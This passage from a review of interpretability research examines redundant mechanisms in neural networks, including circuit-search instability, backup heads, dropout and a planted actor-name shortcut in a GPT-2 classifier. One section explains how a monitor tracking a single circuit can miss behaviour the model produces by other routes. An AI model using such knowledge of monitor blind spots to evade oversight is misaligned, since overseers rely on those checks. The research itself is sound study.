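Another test provides better evidence that content matters. The first term in the argument should not affect whether the model prefers C to B. On average, changing that term had no effect on the logit difference when the terms were letters, but lowered it by 0.66 when they were words, although the effect varied widely between sentences. This does not show that beliefs consistently work against logic. Llama 3.2 1B completed 81% of syllogisms correctly with true premises and 70% with false ones, while Pythia-1B completed 31% correctly with true premises and 43% with false ones.

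#### Judging whether an argument is valid

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to label arguments as valid or invalid. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, covering every combination of valid or invalid with plausible or implausible. A linear probe could recover both validity and plausibility from the model's internal activity, most accurately about three quarters of the way through the layers.

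They then steered the models by adding a vector to the residual stream. This vector was the average activity on arguments the model had judged correctly minus the average on those it had judged wrongly. Adding it generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, no fixed amount of the vector improved overall accuracy. The researchers therefore compared the model's activity on each new argument with its activity on labelled examples, guessed from the closest matches whether the argument was valid, and added or subtracted the vector accordingly. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%.

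The model's activity therefore contained more information about validity than its answers did. However, a classifier outside the model used that information, with the help of labelled examples, to push the answer toward the correct one. The experiment does not show that the model has its own mechanism that uses the information but is overridden. Valentino and colleagues did not trace a circuit, and the circuit that Kim and colleagues traced completes arguments without evaluating their validity.

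A general preference for one label could also explain some of the errors. Valentino and colleagues measured the content effect by averaging two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that always answered "valid" would have gaps of 0 and 100 points, and so a content effect of 50, even though it ignored the content. Llama 3.2 1B had a content effect of 44 and an accuracy of 58%, which is not far from this pattern. Steering towards one label or the other would reduce such a bias whether or not plausibility had caused it.

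The confusion could also arise before any mechanisms conflict. If a model represents validity and plausibility in similar directions, a later component may be unable to read one without the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) analyses the problem at the level of representations.

### Film reviews and actors' names

A more direct way to test for a lost vote is to remove the mechanism that favours the wrong answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this in a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They had added a misleading clue to about 0.3% of the training reviews, with one actor's name appearing only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then tested the model on new reviews with different names inserted:

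| Review | Name that fits the review | Original name | Name that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 87.4% | 69.9% | 33.4% |

A conflicting name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a conflicting name.

Path patching traced the effect mainly to head 11.2, with smaller contributions from heads 10.6 and 10.10. These heads attend to the actor's name and raise the score of the label associated with it, using information that MLP layers, especially the first, added at the name's position. To test this account, the researchers ran positive reviews with a neutral name but gave these heads the signals from the negative actor's name. This reproduced more than half of the drop in accuracy that the negative actor's name itself caused.

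In one trained model, ablating the heads that produce the label reduced the average effect of a conflicting name from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The rest of the network could evidently classify most of these reviews without the heads, but its contribution had been too small to outweigh a misleading name. This supports the idea that a correct mechanism can be present but outweighed more directly than the parentheses study does, because the researchers removed the competing mechanism instead of strengthening the correct one.

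The researchers had planted this shortcut themselves, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary errors arise this way. Nearly all of the remaining effect was on negative reviews containing the positive actor's name, where accuracy was 62%, compared with 73% for the original names. Other heads may also respond to the name, or later heads may have compensated for the ablation.

Removing the heads also lowered accuracy when the name fitted the review, by 8 points on positive reviews and 14 on negative ones. This happened because the heads had been contributing to the right answer in those cases.

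## Does a task have one circuit or many?

Wang and colleagues traced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, but researchers now mostly use search algorithms to find circuits. Repeating a search may produce a different circuit that does the task equally well. This could mean that the model has several mechanisms for the task, or only that several circuits meet the search criteria.

### How automated searches work

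A search starts from a graph of all the edges in the model. GPT-2 small has about 32,500, if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. The aim is to find a small subset that reproduces the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. There are three common approaches:

- ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output. It gives each edge the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge for good if the output probabilities change by less than a threshold.
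- Gradient methods estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the edges with the highest scores.
- Mask-learning methods attach an adjustable number to each edge and train these numbers, without changing the model's weights, until a small set of edges does the task.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the mask-learning method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, which requires a circuit to do the task with every other edge set to zero. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied AND and OR gates.)

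After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The search tries to minimise

$$P = P_{\text{errors}} + a\,P_{\text{size}} + b\,P_{\text{rest}} + c\,P_{\text{reuse}}$$

The first three terms penalise wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits whose removal leaves the model able to do the task. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the other penalties count relative to errors. The last term is new:

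$$P_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and $l_e$ is the adjustable number for edge $e$. The function $\sigma$ maps $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the search is likely to keep the edge.

### Two circuits, then twenty

On name completion in GPT-2 small, the search found two circuits that were both perfectly accurate:

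| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy alone | Model's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but roughly twice what would be expected by chance. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

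Accuracy is a lenient measure here because an answer counts as correct if the right name scores higher than the other name. Guessing gives 50%, and a circuit can reach 100% with a much smaller logit difference than the model's. The circuits also share 64% of their components, so they differ mainly in how they connect those components.

Chen and colleagues then collected twenty circuits, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. The circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, but only 11 appeared in all twenty, which the researchers take as evidence against a common core. However, the circuits do share a small set of edges that can perform most of the task, since the 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them.

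For completing code documentation and for several grammar tasks, pairs of circuits for the same task overlapped by 5% to 11%. Other search methods also gave varying results. For example, ACDC found a different circuit when it tested the heads within each layer in a different order, even though those heads run in parallel.

How much the circuits differ depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another mask-learning method, the lowest overlap between two name-completion circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. So some of the alternative circuits qualify only because most of the model's output isn't tested.

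### Three different claims

Chen and colleagues conclude that several circuits for the same task are present and active while the model operates normally. Their results need to distinguish between three claims:

- The search has many solutions, because several small circuits each do the task when they run alone.
- The model can use several routes, so it still does the task by one route when a researcher disables another.
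- The model does use several routes at once, and more than one contributes to the answer in an intact run.

Two separate circuits can each perform a task alone even when the full model needs both. Suppose four edges add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model subtracts 5, so the intact model has a difference of 3. The first two edges give a difference of 4 when they run alone, and so do the last two, so a search could return two accurate circuits with no edges in common. But removing either pair from the intact model leaves a difference of −1, and the model gives the wrong answer.

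Circuits A and B show the same pattern. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. If B were an independent route, the model should still have succeeded. Either the 96 edges B shares with A are essential, or the rest of the model outweighs what remains of B. The search was also unlikely to find two independent routes, because it penalises any circuit whose removal leaves the model able to do the task.

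Ablating components in the model itself gives better evidence for the second claim. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Supporting the third claim requires measuring what each route contributes in an intact run. For example, a date influences factual recall through two routes, and the model usually uses both.

### Why searches have many solutions

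In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of searching for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that were always correct. Each had, on average, 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

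They call this non-identifiability, meaning that the standards for a good explanation do not single one out. Since they counted every circuit that worked, some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. But the problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they tested only the sparser circuits.

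Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network trained on more tasks has fewer spare parts for each one. They ran the circuits in isolation, so the experiment supports the claim that a task can have many solutions but does not show which circuits the networks used.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why different circuits can give the same answers. Let $J_e(x)$ be the contribution of edge $e$ to the logits on prompt $x$. The theorem assumes that there are two sets of edges, $E_A$ and $E_B$, with little overlap and almost equal total contributions on every prompt:

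$$\max_x \left\| \sum_{e \in E_A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in E_B} J_e(x) \right\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The theorem also assumes that contributions add, that running a circuit alone changes each logit by at most $\delta$, and that the model's top answer leads by more than $2\delta$. Under these conditions the lead cannot disappear, so both circuits give the same answers as the model. But the theorem assumes that two matching sets exist, which is the main thing in doubt.

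The proof uses a counting argument that is meant to fill this gap. There are more than $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges. If we sort the logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts into ten ranges, there are only $10^{1000}$ possible patterns of results, so many circuits must produce the same pattern. However, two circuits can match by giving the same wrong answers. The counting argument makes matching circuits likely, but their accuracy depends on the assumption about small changes to the logits.

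### A circuit that may work only in isolation

An optimised circuit might do the task in a way that the intact model does not. Chen and colleagues probably found an example when they searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that still worked. That set is a chain of three edges, which runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. Alone, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

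Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which attends to "Mary" in the intact model and lowers its score. The three-edge circuit cuts the head's query and key inputs, so the head should attend equally to every word. If it still lowers the score of each word it attends to, it would lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would score higher because it appears less often.

This explanation is inferred from the circuit's wiring and still needs a direct test. But without query and key inputs, the head cannot pick out "Mary" as it does in the intact model, where it makes the right answer less likely. The same head can therefore make an answer more likely in an isolated circuit and less likely in the full model.

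Chen and colleagues also found that removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong name. The reason is unclear, since the edges form a chain and cutting one should already stop the signal along it. Testing the edges only one at a time would not have revealed their joint importance.

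When the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It found accurate circuits after they separated the sentences by the order of the names. They conclude that other circuits can avoid these edges, but the separated tasks are easier. If "Mary" always comes before "John" in sentences where John gives the drink, the right answer is always the first name, and a circuit does not have to detect which name is repeated.

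### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Circuits with different edges may carry out the same steps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by comparing how models copy rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model had to complete the repetition with the sixth word.

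The researchers used four frequency bands and a control condition that drew on all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new data each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had little to do with word frequency. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped by only 38% on average, nearly the same as the 37% for circuits from different bands.

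Bayat Makou and colleagues next tested whether the edges found in only one band were specialised for it. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band, such as the rarest. In the largest model, these additions raised accuracy by an average of 76 percentage points on the band they came from and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

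#### Finding the shared core

The size of the shared core depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. If several edges can do the same job, each search may leave out a different one, and none of them will appear in every circuit. The 11 edges common to Chen and colleagues' twenty circuits may therefore understate how much those circuits share.

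A test on the full models also supports a single mechanism. The researchers ran a model on one prompt and replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from another prompt. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but those found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

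Removing a copying circuit lowered the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. The edges outside a circuit therefore could not do the task on their own, even though other searches had selected many of them. The researchers conclude that their results show that the searches are unstable and that many circuits are valid, but do not establish that the models have several independent ways of doing the task.

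#### A test with two known mechanisms

To check that their method could detect more than one mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried it on networks with two. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The other was to ignore the earlier text and answer from a memorised table.

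Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the circuit search on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when different prompts require them. The experiment does not show whether it can detect two mechanisms working on the same prompt. The experiment also used networks trained for the purpose, whose mechanisms may be easier to separate than those in an ordinary language model.

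### Edges or whole components?

Two circuits can look different or alike depending on which edges researchers keep when they test them. An edge-level test lets only the selected edges carry their normal signals. A component-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the component-level test keeps the other 99 as well.

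A component-level test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and about 97% in the component-level test. The gap between the tests was 85 percentage points in that model and 22 in the smallest.

Chen and colleagues used edge-level tests, so this problem does not explain the accuracy of their circuits. But the choice between comparing edges and comparing components does affect how different the circuits seem. In the code-documentation task, one pair of circuits shared only 11% of their edges but 93% of their components. Someone who describes a mechanism by its heads and MLP layers could reasonably call these one circuit, while someone who describes it by its connections would call them two.

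### One circuit that contains several mechanisms

Conversely, a search can wrongly combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the circuit's faithfulness on each task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with the whole circuit ablated.

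| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks, even though neither the addition circuit nor the box circuit worked well on the other's task. It was mostly a combination of those two circuits. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

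Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven pairs neither did. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are therefore the best evidence for different mechanisms.

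To separate such cases, the researchers group the examples before searching for circuits. For each example, they list the edges with the largest attributions and reduce the list to 20 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar numbers, and an ordinary search finds a circuit for each group.

This grouping kept the variants largely apart in all seven pairs with no transfer. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. In the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to make in these tests, which required already knowing the variants.

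Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, find a circuit for every input and keep the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. This removes components that matter only occasionally. But if half the inputs used one mechanism and half used another, a threshold above 50% could remove everything except the components the two mechanisms share.

Grouping examples tests something different from Chen and colleagues' search. It can show that a model uses different routes for different prompts, but not that it uses more than one route on the same prompt.

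### Monitoring or editing a model at one circuit

A monitor that tracks one circuit may miss a behaviour that the model can also produce by other routes. This could happen even within a narrow task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A monitor based on that circuit might work well in testing but fail on longer lists. An inactive circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model is not doing the task, and even weaker evidence that it has no understanding of the task.

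An edit could fail for a similar reason. Cutting any one of the three edges in GPT-2 small left name completion almost intact, while cutting two disrupted it. Removing a whole copying circuit from a Pythia model did stop the copying, but each circuit included the shared core, and other abilities may depend on those edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three separate searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit on every kind of input under study. This should help researchers find the stable parts of a mechanism, but it may not reveal a dormant backup, because all the searches start from the intact model.

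A successful edit also does not prove that the researcher has found the pathway the model normally uses. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues argued that such interventions can give a misleading account of the mechanism, while Wu and colleagues replied that the account can still help predict and control the model. Such an account may be enough for an edit, which only has to change the behaviour, but a monitor has to read a pathway that the model uses without intervention.

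None of these studies tested a monitor or a lasting edit. The closest example is the film-review classifier, where misleading names still had some effect after Eshuijs and colleagues removed the heads that responded to them. The researchers found this remaining effect by testing the whole model again, and would have missed it if they had checked only the removed heads.

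## Why do networks end up with more than one mechanism?

Nobody designs a network's mechanisms by hand, so any extra ones must come from its architecture or its training. Researchers have proposed several causes but have tested most of them only in small networks.

### Outputs that add

A transformer adds up its components' outputs, so two mechanisms can contribute to one answer without anything to reconcile them. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested whether this kind of architecture also tolerates losing parts. They compared two types of image classifier. Each block in a residual network adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer, while each layer in the older VGG design passes on only its own output.

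With an input $y_0$ and two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$, a residual network computes

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$$

In a network with two residual blocks, the signal can pass through both blocks, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has a single path through all its layers.

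Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to about 20%.

Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths behave like a committee of networks that don't depend strongly on one another. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposes instead that successive blocks refine one shared estimate. Deleting a block would then leave a slightly rougher estimate, even if the network had no second route to the answer. The VGG network was also much shallower, so each deletion removed a larger share of it. The experiment is good evidence that residual networks tolerate losing blocks, but it doesn't show that addition causes a network to learn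 duplicates.

### Dropout

McGrath and colleagues found that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout could still encourage backups, as Wang and colleagues suggested, because randomly disabling parts of a network during training favors spreading its computation across several parts.

Dropout does have this effect in small networks. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of five neurons each to recognise handwritten digits. In some of the networks, they switched off one random neuron in one of these layers on every training pass. After training, they set each neuron to zero in turn. This lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average in the layers trained with dropout, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. With all neurons working, both kinds of network were about equally accurate.

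Dropout seems to have achieved this mostly without copying the information into more neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues used two measures, where $X_i$ is one neuron's activity, $X$ is the activity of the whole layer, $X_{-i}$ is that of all the other neurons, and $Y$ is the correct digit. The mutual information $I$ is the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

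The redundancy $\bar r$ is the average number of neurons that can each provide a piece of information on their own. The vulnerability $\bar v$ is the average number of neurons that are needed to provide it. Three identical copies of a neuron give $\bar r = 3$ and $\bar v = 0$. If the information requires all three neurons together, $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 3$. If any two of the three are enough but one is not, both values are 0.

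Dropout reduced vulnerability about a hundredfold but increased redundancy only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. So the remaining neurons could compensate for a lost one mainly in combination, as in the last example.

Spreading information out may also leave less room for other information. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks to judge whether groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. They estimated the number of features in each network from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity:

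$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$, but if one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dropout reduced $F$ by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature came to occupy several neurons, which left room for fewer features. They did not test this explanation directly, and accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

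The evidence from language models is less direct. For *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and Pythia models with different amounts of dropout, and those trained without it predicted text better. When they tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, one editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well with or without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, making it harder to change. However, they did not look for these copies, and the results from the second method do not support the idea. Removing groups of heads from models like these would test Wang and colleagues' suggestion more directly.

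### Spare capacity

Redundant heads also form without dropout when a network has more heads than it needs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels changed between prompts, so the network couldn't memorise them. It learned to use induction heads to find the earlier copy of the character, and reached 99.99% accuracy.

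Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% when the strongest one was the only head switched on in that layer. It was also about 98% when only that head was switched off, because the weaker heads' contributions added up. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active throughout. Whichever head they chose, the network learned the training task almost perfectly, but more slowly than with all eight. The network therefore didn't need several induction heads. Several probably form partly because each can reduce the error by itself, so training strengthens them all at once until little error remains.

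The heads also seem to affect one another's development. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest to learn when trained alone. It may have emerged so early in the full network because the strongest head had already made its task easier.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by training networks to compress photographs of faces into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. As they widened this layer from 12 to 20 neurons, redundancy rose, and vulnerability fell by a factor of roughly 100. This is direct evidence that extra width can lead to redundancy, but it doesn't show whether a wider language model would have more backup heads.

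### Many solutions with the same loss

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and many combinations of weights can have the same loss. For example, suppose two heads add $w_1$ and $w_2$ to a logit difference, and the loss is lowest when $w_1 + w_2 = 3$. The values (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (4, −1) are equally good. Only (3, 0) and (0, 3) use a single head, so a network that ends up at a random point on this line will almost certainly use both. At some points, such as (4, −1), one head opposes the other.

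Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which can favour some of these solutions. If the penalty is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, it is 9 for (3, 0) and only 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so it favours splitting the total between two heads. But an attention head's output depends on a product of weights. If each contribution is a product $w = uv$ and the penalty is $u^2 + v^2$, the smallest possible penalty for a contribution is $2|w|$. The total is then 6 for both (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and 10 for (4, −1). So the penalty may discourage heads from opposing each other without favouring either one head or two.

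This explanation is mostly conjecture for real networks. The single-head experiments show that different heads can learn the same task about equally well. Singh and colleagues also gave a new network the first layer of a trained one and trained only the second layer. The new network learned much faster if both networks had started with the same random weights. Networks with different starting weights had apparently learned to pass on the same information in different forms. This helps explain why mechanisms vary between networks, but it is weaker evidence about why one network has several. A better test would be to train many networks to the same loss and count how many rely on a single mechanism.

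### Early methods that remain

A network might also have several mechanisms because it learned a crude method first and kept it after learning a better one. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the weaker circles in their modular addition network arose this way. In the induction-head experiment, however, the first-layer heads' early direct contribution to the output faded. By the end of training, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

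In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two competing strategies in a similar transformer. This time each type of character kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two labelled examples in the prompt always showed the same type of character as the question. The network could match the question to that example and copy its label, or it could remember the character's label and pick it from the two in the prompt.

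The researchers swapped the two labels in test prompts to find out which strategy the network was using. Early in training, it mostly used the labels in the prompt, and later it used the ones it had memorized. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the prompt-based strategy faded.

The strategies used almost the same second layer, which found a label in the prompt and copied it to the output. The network moved from one strategy to another through changes in its first layer. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour at each stage hardly changed, except at the very beginning. The shared layer also helped the first strategy form. On data that only this strategy could solve, a new network learned slowly, but quickly when given the original network's finished second layer.

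Singh and colleagues explain the change with a toy model whose loss is

$$L = (L_1 + \mu)L_2 + \alpha\|a\|^2\|d\|^2$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure how far each strategy is from working perfectly. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are the parts unique to the first and second strategies, and the last term penalises having both. If $\mu$ is above zero, only the second strategy can reduce the loss to zero. The first still forms sooner because it has fewer numbers to learn, but it then fades. If $\mu$ is zero, both are equally good in the end, and the first strategy stays because it forms faster.

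To test this, researchers made the first strategy easier by using the identical drawing as the matching example in the prompt, instead of another drawing of the same character. The first strategy then persisted, and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. In these experiments, an early method survived if it remained good enough at the task, not just because it came first.

### A model of cell biology

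If redundancy comes from the architecture or the training, it should also appear in transformers that process other kinds of data. Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed related features from it alone, in pairs and in threes. There were eight groups of three, seven of them concerned with a single biological process such as cell division. Kendiukhov measured how much each removal changed features in layer 17 and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

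$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

Each $d$ is a change measured in standard deviations. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. If removing any one feature has an effect of 1, removing two has an effect of 1.48 and removing three has an effect of 1.77, so the second feature adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29.

Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, but interchangeable mechanisms would produce the opposite result:

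| How A and B combine | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds a separate share | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| Geneformer pairs, scaled | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

A ratio below 1 means the effects overlap. For the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, the ratio was 1.9. Kendiukhov takes the near absence of ratios above 1 as evidence that Geneformer has no mechanisms that need several features at once, but such a mechanism would give a ratio below 1, as the second row of the table shows.

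The features could also form a chain. Each group contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so removing the first might also weaken the others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, found such chains in Geneformer. For example, a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives one in layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. One could test this by removing the first feature while holding the later two at their normal values. If the features form a chain, most of the effect of removing the first should disappear.

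*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that removing various sets of Geneformer's 324 attention heads hardly affected the model's predictions about changes to genes. This could be because the model has duplicate mechanisms, or because the removed heads don't matter for those predictions.

### Is redundancy useful?

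Queloz and Beckmann argue that multiple mechanisms can make a model more efficient, robust and accurate. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence. In modular addition, using several frequencies gives the right answer a much larger margin over wrong answers than using one. In the induction-head experiment, extra heads mainly made learning faster.

In a network trained without dropout, backups more likely exist because they do useful work on other text, or because they contribute a little even while the main mechanism is working, than because they protect against losing a component. No component goes missing during training, so being able to replace one doesn't reduce the loss. A completely dormant backup also has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't strengthen it.

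Preventing a second mechanism from forming would test its usefulness better than removing it afterwards, because the rest of a trained network may already depend on it. The single-head experiments did this on a small scale, but the reported comparison covers only learning speed and performance on the training task. A fuller experiment would also compare matched networks, trained with and without the restriction, on unfamiliar inputs. If the restricted network learned as quickly and performed as well on all the inputs, the extra mechanisms would be a by-product.

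## Does a person use one mechanism for one task?

The claim that language models are unusually fragmented depends on a comparison with people. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain also does many things at once, but think people's abilities still tend to go together because of internal coordination, outside support or both. Arithmetic is a good test of the comparison because researchers have studied how both people and language models add.

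### Children who add in several ways

Psychologists long believed that first and second graders add small numbers in one way, called the min strategy. For 3 + 6, a child would start from the larger number and count "6, 7, 8, 9". The strategy is named for the number of counts, which equals the smaller of the two numbers. Solution times supported the idea because they rose linearly with the smaller number.

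*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes an experiment published a year earlier that also asked children how they had found each answer. The average times again rose with the smaller number, but the children reported five strategies, and most used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. When Siegler separated the times by reported strategy, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance on trials where children said they had used the min strategy, and less than 40% on the others. The reports therefore seem to have been largely accurate.

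Averages can hide such a mixture. Suppose a child remembers half of the answers, which takes 2 seconds, and counts up for the other half, which takes 2 seconds plus one second per count. If the smaller number is $m$, the average time is $2 + m/2$. This is a straight line, even though the child counted up on only half of the problems.

Later studies also found that each child used several strategies. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes an experiment in which five-year-olds used eight strategies for small sums. Every child used more than one, and a child could switch strategies when the same problem came up again. This variety can increase with age. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that fifth graders used more strategies than third graders. In *Solving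 Math Problems Approximately*, adults were less likely than children to rely on a single strategy.

Siegler also built a computer simulation of how children choose. Each strategy has a strength $s_i$, which depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both on the problem at hand and in general. The probability of choosing strategy $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

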